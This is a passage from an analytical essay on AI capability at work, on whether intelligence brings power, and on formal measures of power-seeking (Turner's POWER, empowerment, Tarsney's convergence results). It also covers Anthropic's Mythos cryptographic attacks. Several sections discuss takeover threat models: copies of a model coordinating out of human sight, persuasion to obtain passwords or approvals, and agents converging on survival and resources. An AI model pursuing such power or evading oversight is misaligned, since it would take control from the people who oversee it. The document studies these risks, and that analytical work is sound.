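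Freelance work shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that clients paid for, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The judges could assess only 218 of its projects, and counting the other 22 as failures would lower its rate to 14.6%.

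The organisers also tried replacing the human judges with AI, and the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. To catch the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which is what current agents are worst at.

AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test built from thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files, gave an even lower figure. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

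All-or-nothing marking can make such results look worse than they are. A model that meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, will meet all ten only 35% of the time. The work is still useful if a person can fix the remaining fault in five minutes, but probably not if they need a day to find it.

### People working with AI

The best-known study of AI's effect on skilled workers is now mainly of historical interest. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

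In February 2026 METR reported the results of its next experiment. Programmers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. These were presumably tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR thought it had probably underestimated the time saved. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

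That caution applies to *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. If laboratory work that AI can't speed up takes half of a project's time, doing the rest instantly would only double the project's speed.

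Sometimes someone else has to check the AI's work, and the person who sent it may well count it as time saved. Jones describes a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to redo.

### How quickly has AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can have access to an AI product without using it for much. They are responding to a statistic often cited as evidence of fast adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a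 diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

More recent surveys, at least those of researchers, give different results. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,200 researchers and found that 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier, according to *Elsevier reports*, from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues used it every day. Researchers are not typical workers, but their habits have changed within a year or two.

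One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows both how slowly people can adopt a new AI capability and how quickly that can change. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Having to select the model from a menu had apparently held people back, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one update.

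Critics also object that the personal computer, which people had to buy, is the wrong comparison for software that runs on a phone they already own. They add that surveys of adults miss the companies that build AI into their own systems, and that some firms now write very little code by hand. They also argue that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions and not about the technology, which might still change human life more than electricity did, only later. This last objection seems right, but anyone who makes it accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the change will be slow.

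Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, puts more weight on AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so better AI design can't remove them. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Their comparison with factories also assumes that organisations must rebuild themselves around AI. A firm would have to change much less for an AI that could join as a new employee does, read the shared files and start work. Epoch's test comes close to testing for this ability directly, and so far no model has passed. If one does, the history of electricity will be a much worse guide to how fast AI spreads, though laws, licences and the charity's insurer would still slow it down.

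Even if adoption were slow, we could infer little from that about some dangers. A hacker, for example, can use a new model the day it comes out, without waiting for an industry to reorganise.

### Revenue, layoffs and productivity

Revenue can be evidence that AI is useful outside artificial tests, since companies don't usually keep paying for something useless, but it also depends on price. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the previous Astra, while reporting higher scores for the new model. If customers bought the same amount, OpenAI would earn less from the more capable model. Rising revenue is better evidence, but some of it may come from customers who are still finding out whether AI helps them.

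Layoffs are harder to interpret. An employer may say AI is the reason for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Steady employment doesn't show that AI is weak, either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that any known capability at which radiologists beat AI explains this growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, Hinton may have been less wrong about the software than about the jobs.

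Productivity figures for AI can rest on assumptions instead of measured output. Narayanan's slides, for example, put the gain from generative AI at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points of labour productivity. Both ends of that range are exactly a quarter of the share of working hours in which people used generative AI. The estimate is therefore based on an assumed gain of 25% in each of those hours, with no measurement of what anyone produced.

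A large and lasting rise in output per worker, with no other plausible cause, would be strong evidence that AI can do valuable work. The lack of such a rise is weak evidence that AI can't, because price, regulation, bad management or a shortage of people to check the results might equally explain it.

### Who has overestimated AI at work?

Anyone who infers from a benchmark that a model can take over a professional's job is overestimating the model. This is true even for the best models of late 2026 and for computer-based work at an organisation that knows AI well. People who judge AI by how much time they feel it saves them may be overestimating it too.

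The opposite mistake is to treat a low score as a lasting limit. In October 2025 Jones wrote that, going by the Remote Labor Index, AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". That was reasonable when the success rate was 2.5%, but by the following summer the rate was more than six times as high. An employer who relied on the 2025 figure, or on METR's first trial, would have underestimated the next year's models.

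The remaining weaknesses are also getting harder to see. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. The model used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, then wrote six playable games, all on the first try. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says the problem there is no longer simple errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most benchmarks state exactly what they want, so they would hardly detect that fault, though a tenant who doesn't know which facts matter would run into it straight away.

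## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Suppose a new version of the legal model is better at law than any barrister but still has no login for the court's website. Its capability has risen, but its power-to has hardly changed. Yet people often infer "more powerful than us" directly from "more intelligent than us", and Carlsmith describes a background picture in which intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force".

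To turn greater intelligence into greater power, a system would need several other things. It needs information that it can't work out by thinking, such as what a landlord said on the phone. It needs money and some physical means of acting, even if only a computer that somebody keeps switched on. It needs legal authority for many acts and other people's cooperation for most. It also needs time, since preparing an argument faster doesn't bring a court hearing forward.

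A defender of the inference can reply that an intelligent system would get these things for itself. It might sell advice to earn money, pay someone to fetch documents, and persuade a solicitor to file the appeal. Much of the disagreement is about how many of these things the system could get through its intelligence, and how many it would need other people to give it.

People can also give power to a system with little intelligence. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that the existential threat comes from "super-power" rather than superintelligence, because an AI much less intelligent than a person would be a threat if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of writing on existential risk from AI, finds that this writing seldom considers infrastructure, social agency or politics, which provide most of what a system needs besides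 intelligence to have power.

### Patel and the most intelligent man in the world

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence, in conversation, as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, accepts the criticism. By that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and intelligence brings power only because power is already part of the definition.

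If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, Patel suspects it is even less correlated with extreme power than height is, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doesn't think that kind of intelligence has much to do with power.

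The example of the rulers damages the original definition less than Patel allows, because it compares people in very different positions. If Trump and a physicist swapped jobs, the physicist would command the army. To find out which is better at achieving goals, we would have to start them with the same office, money and friends. Stalin is a harder case, since he was a cobbler's son who began with none of these. He must have been very good at something, but many other revolutionaries with similar talents ended up in prison or dead, so his success is also evidence of luck.

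We should also expect a weak correlation at the top if intelligence matters a good deal but other things matter too. One reader asked in reply to Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person presumably couldn't, although a president may need charisma and a taste for risk more than another ten points of IQ. Human IQs also cover a narrow range, so we can't learn much from correlations among people about a system far outside it. Patel's point about today's results is stronger, because a model's success at programming is poor evidence that it could win anyone's trust, let alone an election.

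### Capability, power and "power-intelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" and discuss capability and power separately. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", which is close to power-to. In these terms, the worry about AI is that rising capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to limit the power that capable systems acquire. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think this is hopeless, and concentrate on making powerful systems act in human interests.

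The definition of power is very broad. The bacteria that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen modified their environment more than any government has, without any intelligence. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to separate intelligence from power. It also shows that the definition leaves out whether someone gets their way, which is what Weber cared about. An AI that crashed an electricity grid by accident would have modified its environment a great deal, but Carlsmith's argument is about systems that can plan and steer.

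*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), published in *AI and Ethics*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of things people can, may be the wrong concept for picking out the most dangerous systems. An agent's abilities and strategies depend on the other agents around it, which the usual idea of AGI leaves out. The article instead proposes "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents, and offers a simple formal model of it.

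On this account, an AI with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if its relations with others also give it some incentive to harm them. The article examines relations of competition, dependence and complementarity. An AI that depends on engineers to keep its data centre running, for instance, has a reason to leave them unharmed, at least until it can replace them. If it wants the same electricity as a nearby town, it competes with the town.

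Power-intelligence helps with Patel's problem about rulers. It covers a class of environments, so nobody scores highly just by holding office in one of them. To score highly, Stalin would have to do well in other parties and countries too. The drawback is that "more power-intelligence brings more influence" is true by definition. Whether training a model to write code or prove theorems raises its power-intelligence is still an empirical question. The answer will also depend on which environments are in the class. The legal model might have great influence among tenants who have nobody else to ask, but none among tenants with lawyers.

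### Physical and economic limits

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*), Mueller (2025) cites physical and economic limits against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have almost unlimited power. Cryptography is a good test case because we can calculate how much physical work an idea saves there.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, but researchers often study versions with fewer, and this attack works on a seven-round version. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack on that version, but still useless in practice because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.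 At a billion messages a second, that would take about 100,000 times the age of the universe.

A better method can sometimes overcome what looks like a physical limit. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, more than anyone could ever collect. Mythos found an attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, but the apparent physical limit on attacking the 13-round version came from the methods people had thought of. Arguments from physical limits are therefore stronger when they rest on something no method could avoid, such as the speed of light, than when they rest on the resources that current methods need.

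Some information is out of reach at any level of intelligence. Nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor think many human affairs are more like coin flips in this respect than people assume. They predict AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes.

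Economic limits depend on what everyone else has. A system that could give better legal advice than any solicitor might earn a fortune if it were the only one, but if anybody can rent a copy, competition will push the price of its advice down toward the cost of running it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automating a task tends to reduce its value along with its cost. So a very capable AI could make its users much better off without making itself, or its owner, rich. This limit disappears if one company has a large lead and keeps its best model to itself.

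Other limits are rules that people have chosen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, and should. For example, the security principle of least privilege gets a program only the access its task requires. But people can remove such limits even if the AI can't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, because human checks slow the work down. They expect the risk of costly errors to keep people from giving in to it. That risk may be enough where errors show up quickly and the firm that made them has to pay.

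### Humans and other species

Perhaps the most familiar argument that intelligence brings power compares humans with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do. If a difference in intelligence put gorillas in this position, an AI with a similar advantage over humans could do the same to us.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to rank them on a single scale. Their better objection is that modern humans differ very little biologically from ancestral humans, but can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. For most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, there were at most a few million people, with no cities, metal or writing. Human brains have stayed more or less the same while human power has grown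 enormously, so better brains can't explain the growth.

But chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and accumulated nothing comparable. People with only stone tools had settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone took up farming. Some mental difference, probably including language and a talent for learning from one another, let humans build up a culture. The species comparison therefore shows that intelligence was necessary for human dominance, but most of the extent of that dominance is due to accumulated culture and growing numbers. We can't infer from the comparison how much extra power a given increase in intelligence would bring.

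An AI wouldn't have to build up a culture from nothing. A language model starts with much of what humans have written down, and a company can run a great many copies of it at once, so cultural development, which was slow for humans, might be quick for AI. But humans have the same culture, and they also have the mines, factories and armies. People can also use AI to defend themselves, which gorillas could not do with human intelligence.

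Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. But if AI comes to need as little help in other fields as it does in chess, people acting with AI's help will add little to what the AI could do alone. Their claim also assumes that the AI does what people want, and whether future systems will do so is one of the main things in dispute.

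### Copies, groups and social skill

Patel thinks intelligence brings more power to groups than to individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain set up a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while average national IQ correlates strongly with how well countries do. The national figures are hard to interpret, since rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Trevithick's story is more useful because it shows that an invention can bring great power to people other than its inventor. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

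Several readers answered that one AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned, and AI systems can communicate with each other more easily than with people. One reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies pursue the same goals in ways that humans would struggle to prevent or even detect. Bales and colleagues also treat copying as a route to power. If Patel is right about groups, AI's ability to form them is a good reason to expect it to become powerful. This also fits Patel's own forecast, since an automated firm would be such a group.

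Anthropic's cryptography work gives some evidence about how well copies cooperate. In one project, a copy of Mythos rejected a promising idea too early. Another copy found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. But in the AES project, the copies shared a blind spot. Early runs ended with the model writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to try anyway, and over the following days sent a few more messages urging it to look for something new. None of the messages contained any cryptography. A group of people with different training might have included someone who didn't think the task was hopeless.

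Copies of a model needn't share goals. If a tenant and a landlord both use the same legal model, two copies will argue against each other. Thousands of copies would act as one group only if they had the same instructions, or if training had given them aims that overrode their instructions. Somebody also has to pay for the computers that run the copies. The AES project used about a billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) and cost roughly $100,000.

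The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum also questions Patel's contrast between the physicist and the politician. It suggests that an AI trained on the right data could in principle have both a great physicist's abstract understanding and Trump's intuitive grasp of people. This seems right as far as it goes, because social skill is a capability like any other, and language models learn from an enormous record of people arguing, bargaining and making friends.

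It is less clear how far AI could surpass people at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in some well-known tests of persuasion had nothing to lose by being persuaded, and that subjects in others had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. *AI is not normal technology* disputes their predictions about both persuasion and forecasting. The tests Narayanan and Kapoor criticise can't settle the disagreement about persuasion, because a person who will give £20 to charity may still refuse to hand over a password.

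Even an AI that was superb at persuasion would have no authority of its own. Convincing a junior clerk that a loan is sound would not get it approved. The AI would have to persuade a manager with the right to approve it, and would depend on that manager continuing to agree. That is enough for some purposes, since one transfer of money or one set of passwords may be all the system needs. But running a company or a country takes cooperation from many people over years, and they have time to change their minds.

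### What the attack on HAWK changed

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a website is genuine. By 2026, HAWK had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency, but nobody was using it to protect anything.

Then a researcher at Anthropic set Mythos to work on it. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, the model found and checked an attack that experts had missed during two years of review. The attack breaks HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, in about 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions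 are still impractical to break.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The cryptographer Daan van Gent, who had been working toward an attack with a colleague, thinks that only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, though if they knew an attack existed, that would have been a large hint. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also says that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and that the model applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before.

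After the 60 hours, the attack was files in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. People did everything that came next. In June Anthropic's staff sent the attack to HAWK's designers. The staff also consulted academics, briefed the US government and companies, and in July published the result and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. Other cryptographers could run the code and see that it recovered keys. The designers, who had the authority to do so, then withdrew HAWK from the process.

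The designers could have made HAWK secure again by doubling the size of its keys, but it would then have lost the efficiency advantage over its rivals that it was designed to have. The attack had such a large effect because HAWK was competing in a contest whose rules and rivals gave people a reason to drop it. If Anthropic's staff had deleted the files instead, Mythos would have been just as capable, but HAWK would have stayed in the contest, at least until somebody else found the weakness.

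The AES result depended heavily on people being able to check the work. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack, so they had to follow the reasoning. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* predicts that this need for human checking will slow progress. Even a true discovery will not persuade a standards agency to change anything if nobody trusts it.

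An attacker might need far less cooperation. Suppose HAWK had already been protecting real websites, with keys small enough to break, and a criminal had found the same weakness. The criminal would have kept it secret and needed no designers, academics or agency to accept it. They would still have needed computers to run the attack, a target, and some way to profit from forged signatures. An AI agent with money and an internet connection might get some of these, but Mythos had neither in its sandbox.

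## Power defined as the ability to reach many goals

Several researchers have formalized Carlsmith's idea of power as having many options. A formal definition lets us compare how much power an agent would have in two different positions, such as in a sealed sandbox or with an account that has money and an internet connection, without knowing what the agent wants. The definitions below are all versions of power-to and apply equally to a person, a company or an AI system.

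### States, rewards and discounting

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power within a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "the dispute is open" or "the tenant has moved out". An action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function *R* represents a goal by giving every state a number for how good it is. A tenant who wants to stay in the flat and one who wants compensation would score the same states differently.

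The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents patience. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is worth γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. For a given goal, V∗(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect if it follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues then define POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

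POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

E stands for an average over many possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is. The agent may follow a different policy for each reward function, which is why having more options raises the average. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The remaining total would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so the fraction at the front converts it into an average reward per step.

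In a simple case, an agent in state *s* must move to one of *n* permanent states and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Whatever the goal, the agent does best by moving to the state with the largest reward, *M*, and collecting *M* at every later step. That is worth *M*(γ + γ² + …), or *M*γ/(1 − γ). The factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels everything except *M*, so POWER is the average of the largest of *n* random numbers. The chance that all *n* of them are below *x* is *x*^*n*, so the average is *n*/(*n* + 1).

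POWER is 0.5 with one option, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. Each extra option adds less than the one before, from 0.17 for the second to under 0.01 for the tenth. An agent with no choice still scores 0.5, because the value of its only possible future averages 0.5 across random goals. POWER measures how well the agent could do, so a score above zero doesn't mean that the agent can affect anything.

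An option also adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay in the state it leads to. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back. For a very patient agent, POWER is then about 0.58. If the agent could stay in the neighbouring state too, POWER would be 0.67.

Reversible moves barely change a patient agent's POWER. If two states are one step apart in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Adjourning a hearing would hardly affect such an agent's POWER, but signing a binding settlement could greatly reduce it.

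### More options, more POWER, for most goals

POWER depends on which goals are averaged over. If the only goal is being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what happens when we shuffle the same rewards among the states.

For example, going left might lead to outcome A, while going right leads to a choice between B and C. The rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and there are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes. Going left is better in the two where A has the 0.9, and going right is better in the other four.

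We could have predicted without counting that left would not win more often than right. If we swap the rewards of A and B in any arrangement where left wins, B has the highest reward, so right wins. Each win for left therefore pairs up with a different win for right.

The general theorem rests on the same pairing. State A has at least as many options as state B if, after we swap some states' labels, A offers a copy of every worthwhile future B offers. A "future" is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting less. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any probability distribution over goals, at least as many of its rearrangements give A higher POWER than B as give A lower POWER than B.

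The copy has to be exact. If B were three steps away and A only one, B would no longer count as a copy of A, and an impatient agent might well prefer A. Turner and colleagues have separate results for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so travelling time doesn't matter to them. They acknowledge that irregular chance events can also make the copy inexact. And "most" means most rearrangements, each counted equally, although the people who design an AI system don't choose its goals at random.

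A state can have more POWER even if agents with most goals have no reason to head for it. In another of the paper's examples, one path leads to three permanent states and a more direct path leads to two of the same three. The longer path has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent with random rewards has reason to take it only if its favourite is the third state, the one the shorter path doesn't reach, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the longer path only adds delay. Its POWER is still higher because POWER averages the size of the gains. The third state can be much better than the other two, while a patient agent loses very little through the delay.

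### Empowerment

An older measure leaves out goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as something that might guide animals when they have no particular task. They observed that a bacterium can do more with sugar nearby, a chimpanzee with status in its group, and a person with money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more moves available usually helps.

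Counting moves can mislead, because several moves may have the same result and others may have random results. Klyubin and colleagues instead used channel capacity, which in information theory is the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line. They treat the agent's next *n* actions as the message, and what its sensors show afterwards as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel in bits:

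empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions A, of I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the actions A and the later sensor reading S. It measures how much someone could learn about the actions from the reading alone. A light switch that always works gives an agent one bit of empowerment, because someone could tell from the lamp exactly how the agent set the switch. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp comes on at random, empowerment is zero.

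In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent could be in after *n* actions. In their introduction, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe an agent that can move north, south, east or west in a maze, or stay put. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or 1.58 bits. Over five steps, empowerment in a maze of 100 squares ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach about 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

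Empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it will do. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. Effects count only if the agent can perceive them. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box the agent can push. If the agent's sensors register the box, empowerment is higher near it, because the agent could leave the box in various places. If the sensors don't register the box, it makes no difference to empowerment.

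Turner and colleagues think POWER gives more sensible results than empowerment. Empowerment requires someone to choose the number of steps *n*, and in some environments it never settles as *n* grows, but alternates between odd and even *n*. It also usually counts only where the agent ends up. For example, an agent might pass through one of two states and then finish in one of two others. Empowerment is one bit whether the first choice fixes the second or the agent can choose freely both times, because there are two possible endings in either case. But an agent that cares about both stages is better off choosing freely. Turner and colleagues concede that measuring whole paths could fix this second problem.

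A measure that counts whole paths can still be high when the paths lead to nothing anyone wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a robot that can give a person one of two sets of controls. One is a board of seven switches connected to nothing the person cares about. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person reach one of four goals at step one, two or three, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board, and the person could then achieve none of the four goals.

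POWER can be wrong in the same way. The seven switches have 128 possible settings. If we gave each setting its own independent random reward, a patient agent could find the best setting and keep it there, so its POWER would be about 0.99. The useful controls lead to only five lasting states, counting the one where the person never moves, so their POWER would be about 0.83. To get the sensible answer, we would have to average over goals that people might actually have, which the formula can't provide.

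### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Both measures assign a number to every position an agent could be in. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines whether any such number could be used to predict which position an agent would probably choose when we don't know its goals. It makes fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues do, with no rewards at each step and no discounting. The agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It has a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

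Every plan leads to a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the outcomes. A tenant's lottery might be a 70% chance of staying in the flat, 20% of leaving with compensation and 10% of eviction. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, and Tarsney treats power as the size of that set. The sizes of two sets can be compared in several ways.

Tarsney represents ignorance about goals by imagining a random agent. The process that generates the agent's utilities must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any possible utilities, and must practically never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent picks at random between equally good options. An advantage is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with it as the position without it, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with it, and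 *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

| Power relation | Position X has more power than position Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery Y does, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, away from its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak only |
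| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's set once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Survival is a clear example of inclusion. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens in the world without it. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others too. Free information works the same way, because the agent can always ignore it. No agent would prefer the smaller set, but some will have no use for the extra lotteries and will choose between the two sets at random, so the convergence is strict but not absolute.

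Interiority means that the agent can shift the probabilities of outcomes in any direction. Suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance, while X lets the agent move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can then do better in X by making the preferred outcome more likely at the other's expense. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power, with some idealisation, come close to this because they help with almost any goal.

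These two relations rank very few real choices. A tenant who accepts a settlement gains a certain payment but gives up the chance of a better judgment, so neither choice's set of lotteries contains the other's. The permuted relations cover more cases because they ignore which particular outcomes the agent can influence, but they also predict less. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while X offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes. The first has probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is Y's lottery with the first two labels swapped. The second has probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. X has more options, but the second lottery attracts only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have chosen X anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to choose X or Y.

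With permuted interiority, the extra lotteries lead some agents that would otherwise have chosen Y to choose X, but not all of them. If Y makes outcome 1 about 80% likely, and X only lets the agent adjust the odds around an 80% chance of outcome 2, an agent that cares mainly about outcome 1 will still choose Y.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow complains that some definitions of power make it true by definition, and therefore uninteresting, that power is useful. Tarsney grants that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks we can still learn something about behaviour from them. For example, an agent with any preferences at all would risk a bad outcome to get power in the sense of interiority, if the risk were small enough.

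### Removing one outcome or boosting one

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will favour. An example with four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

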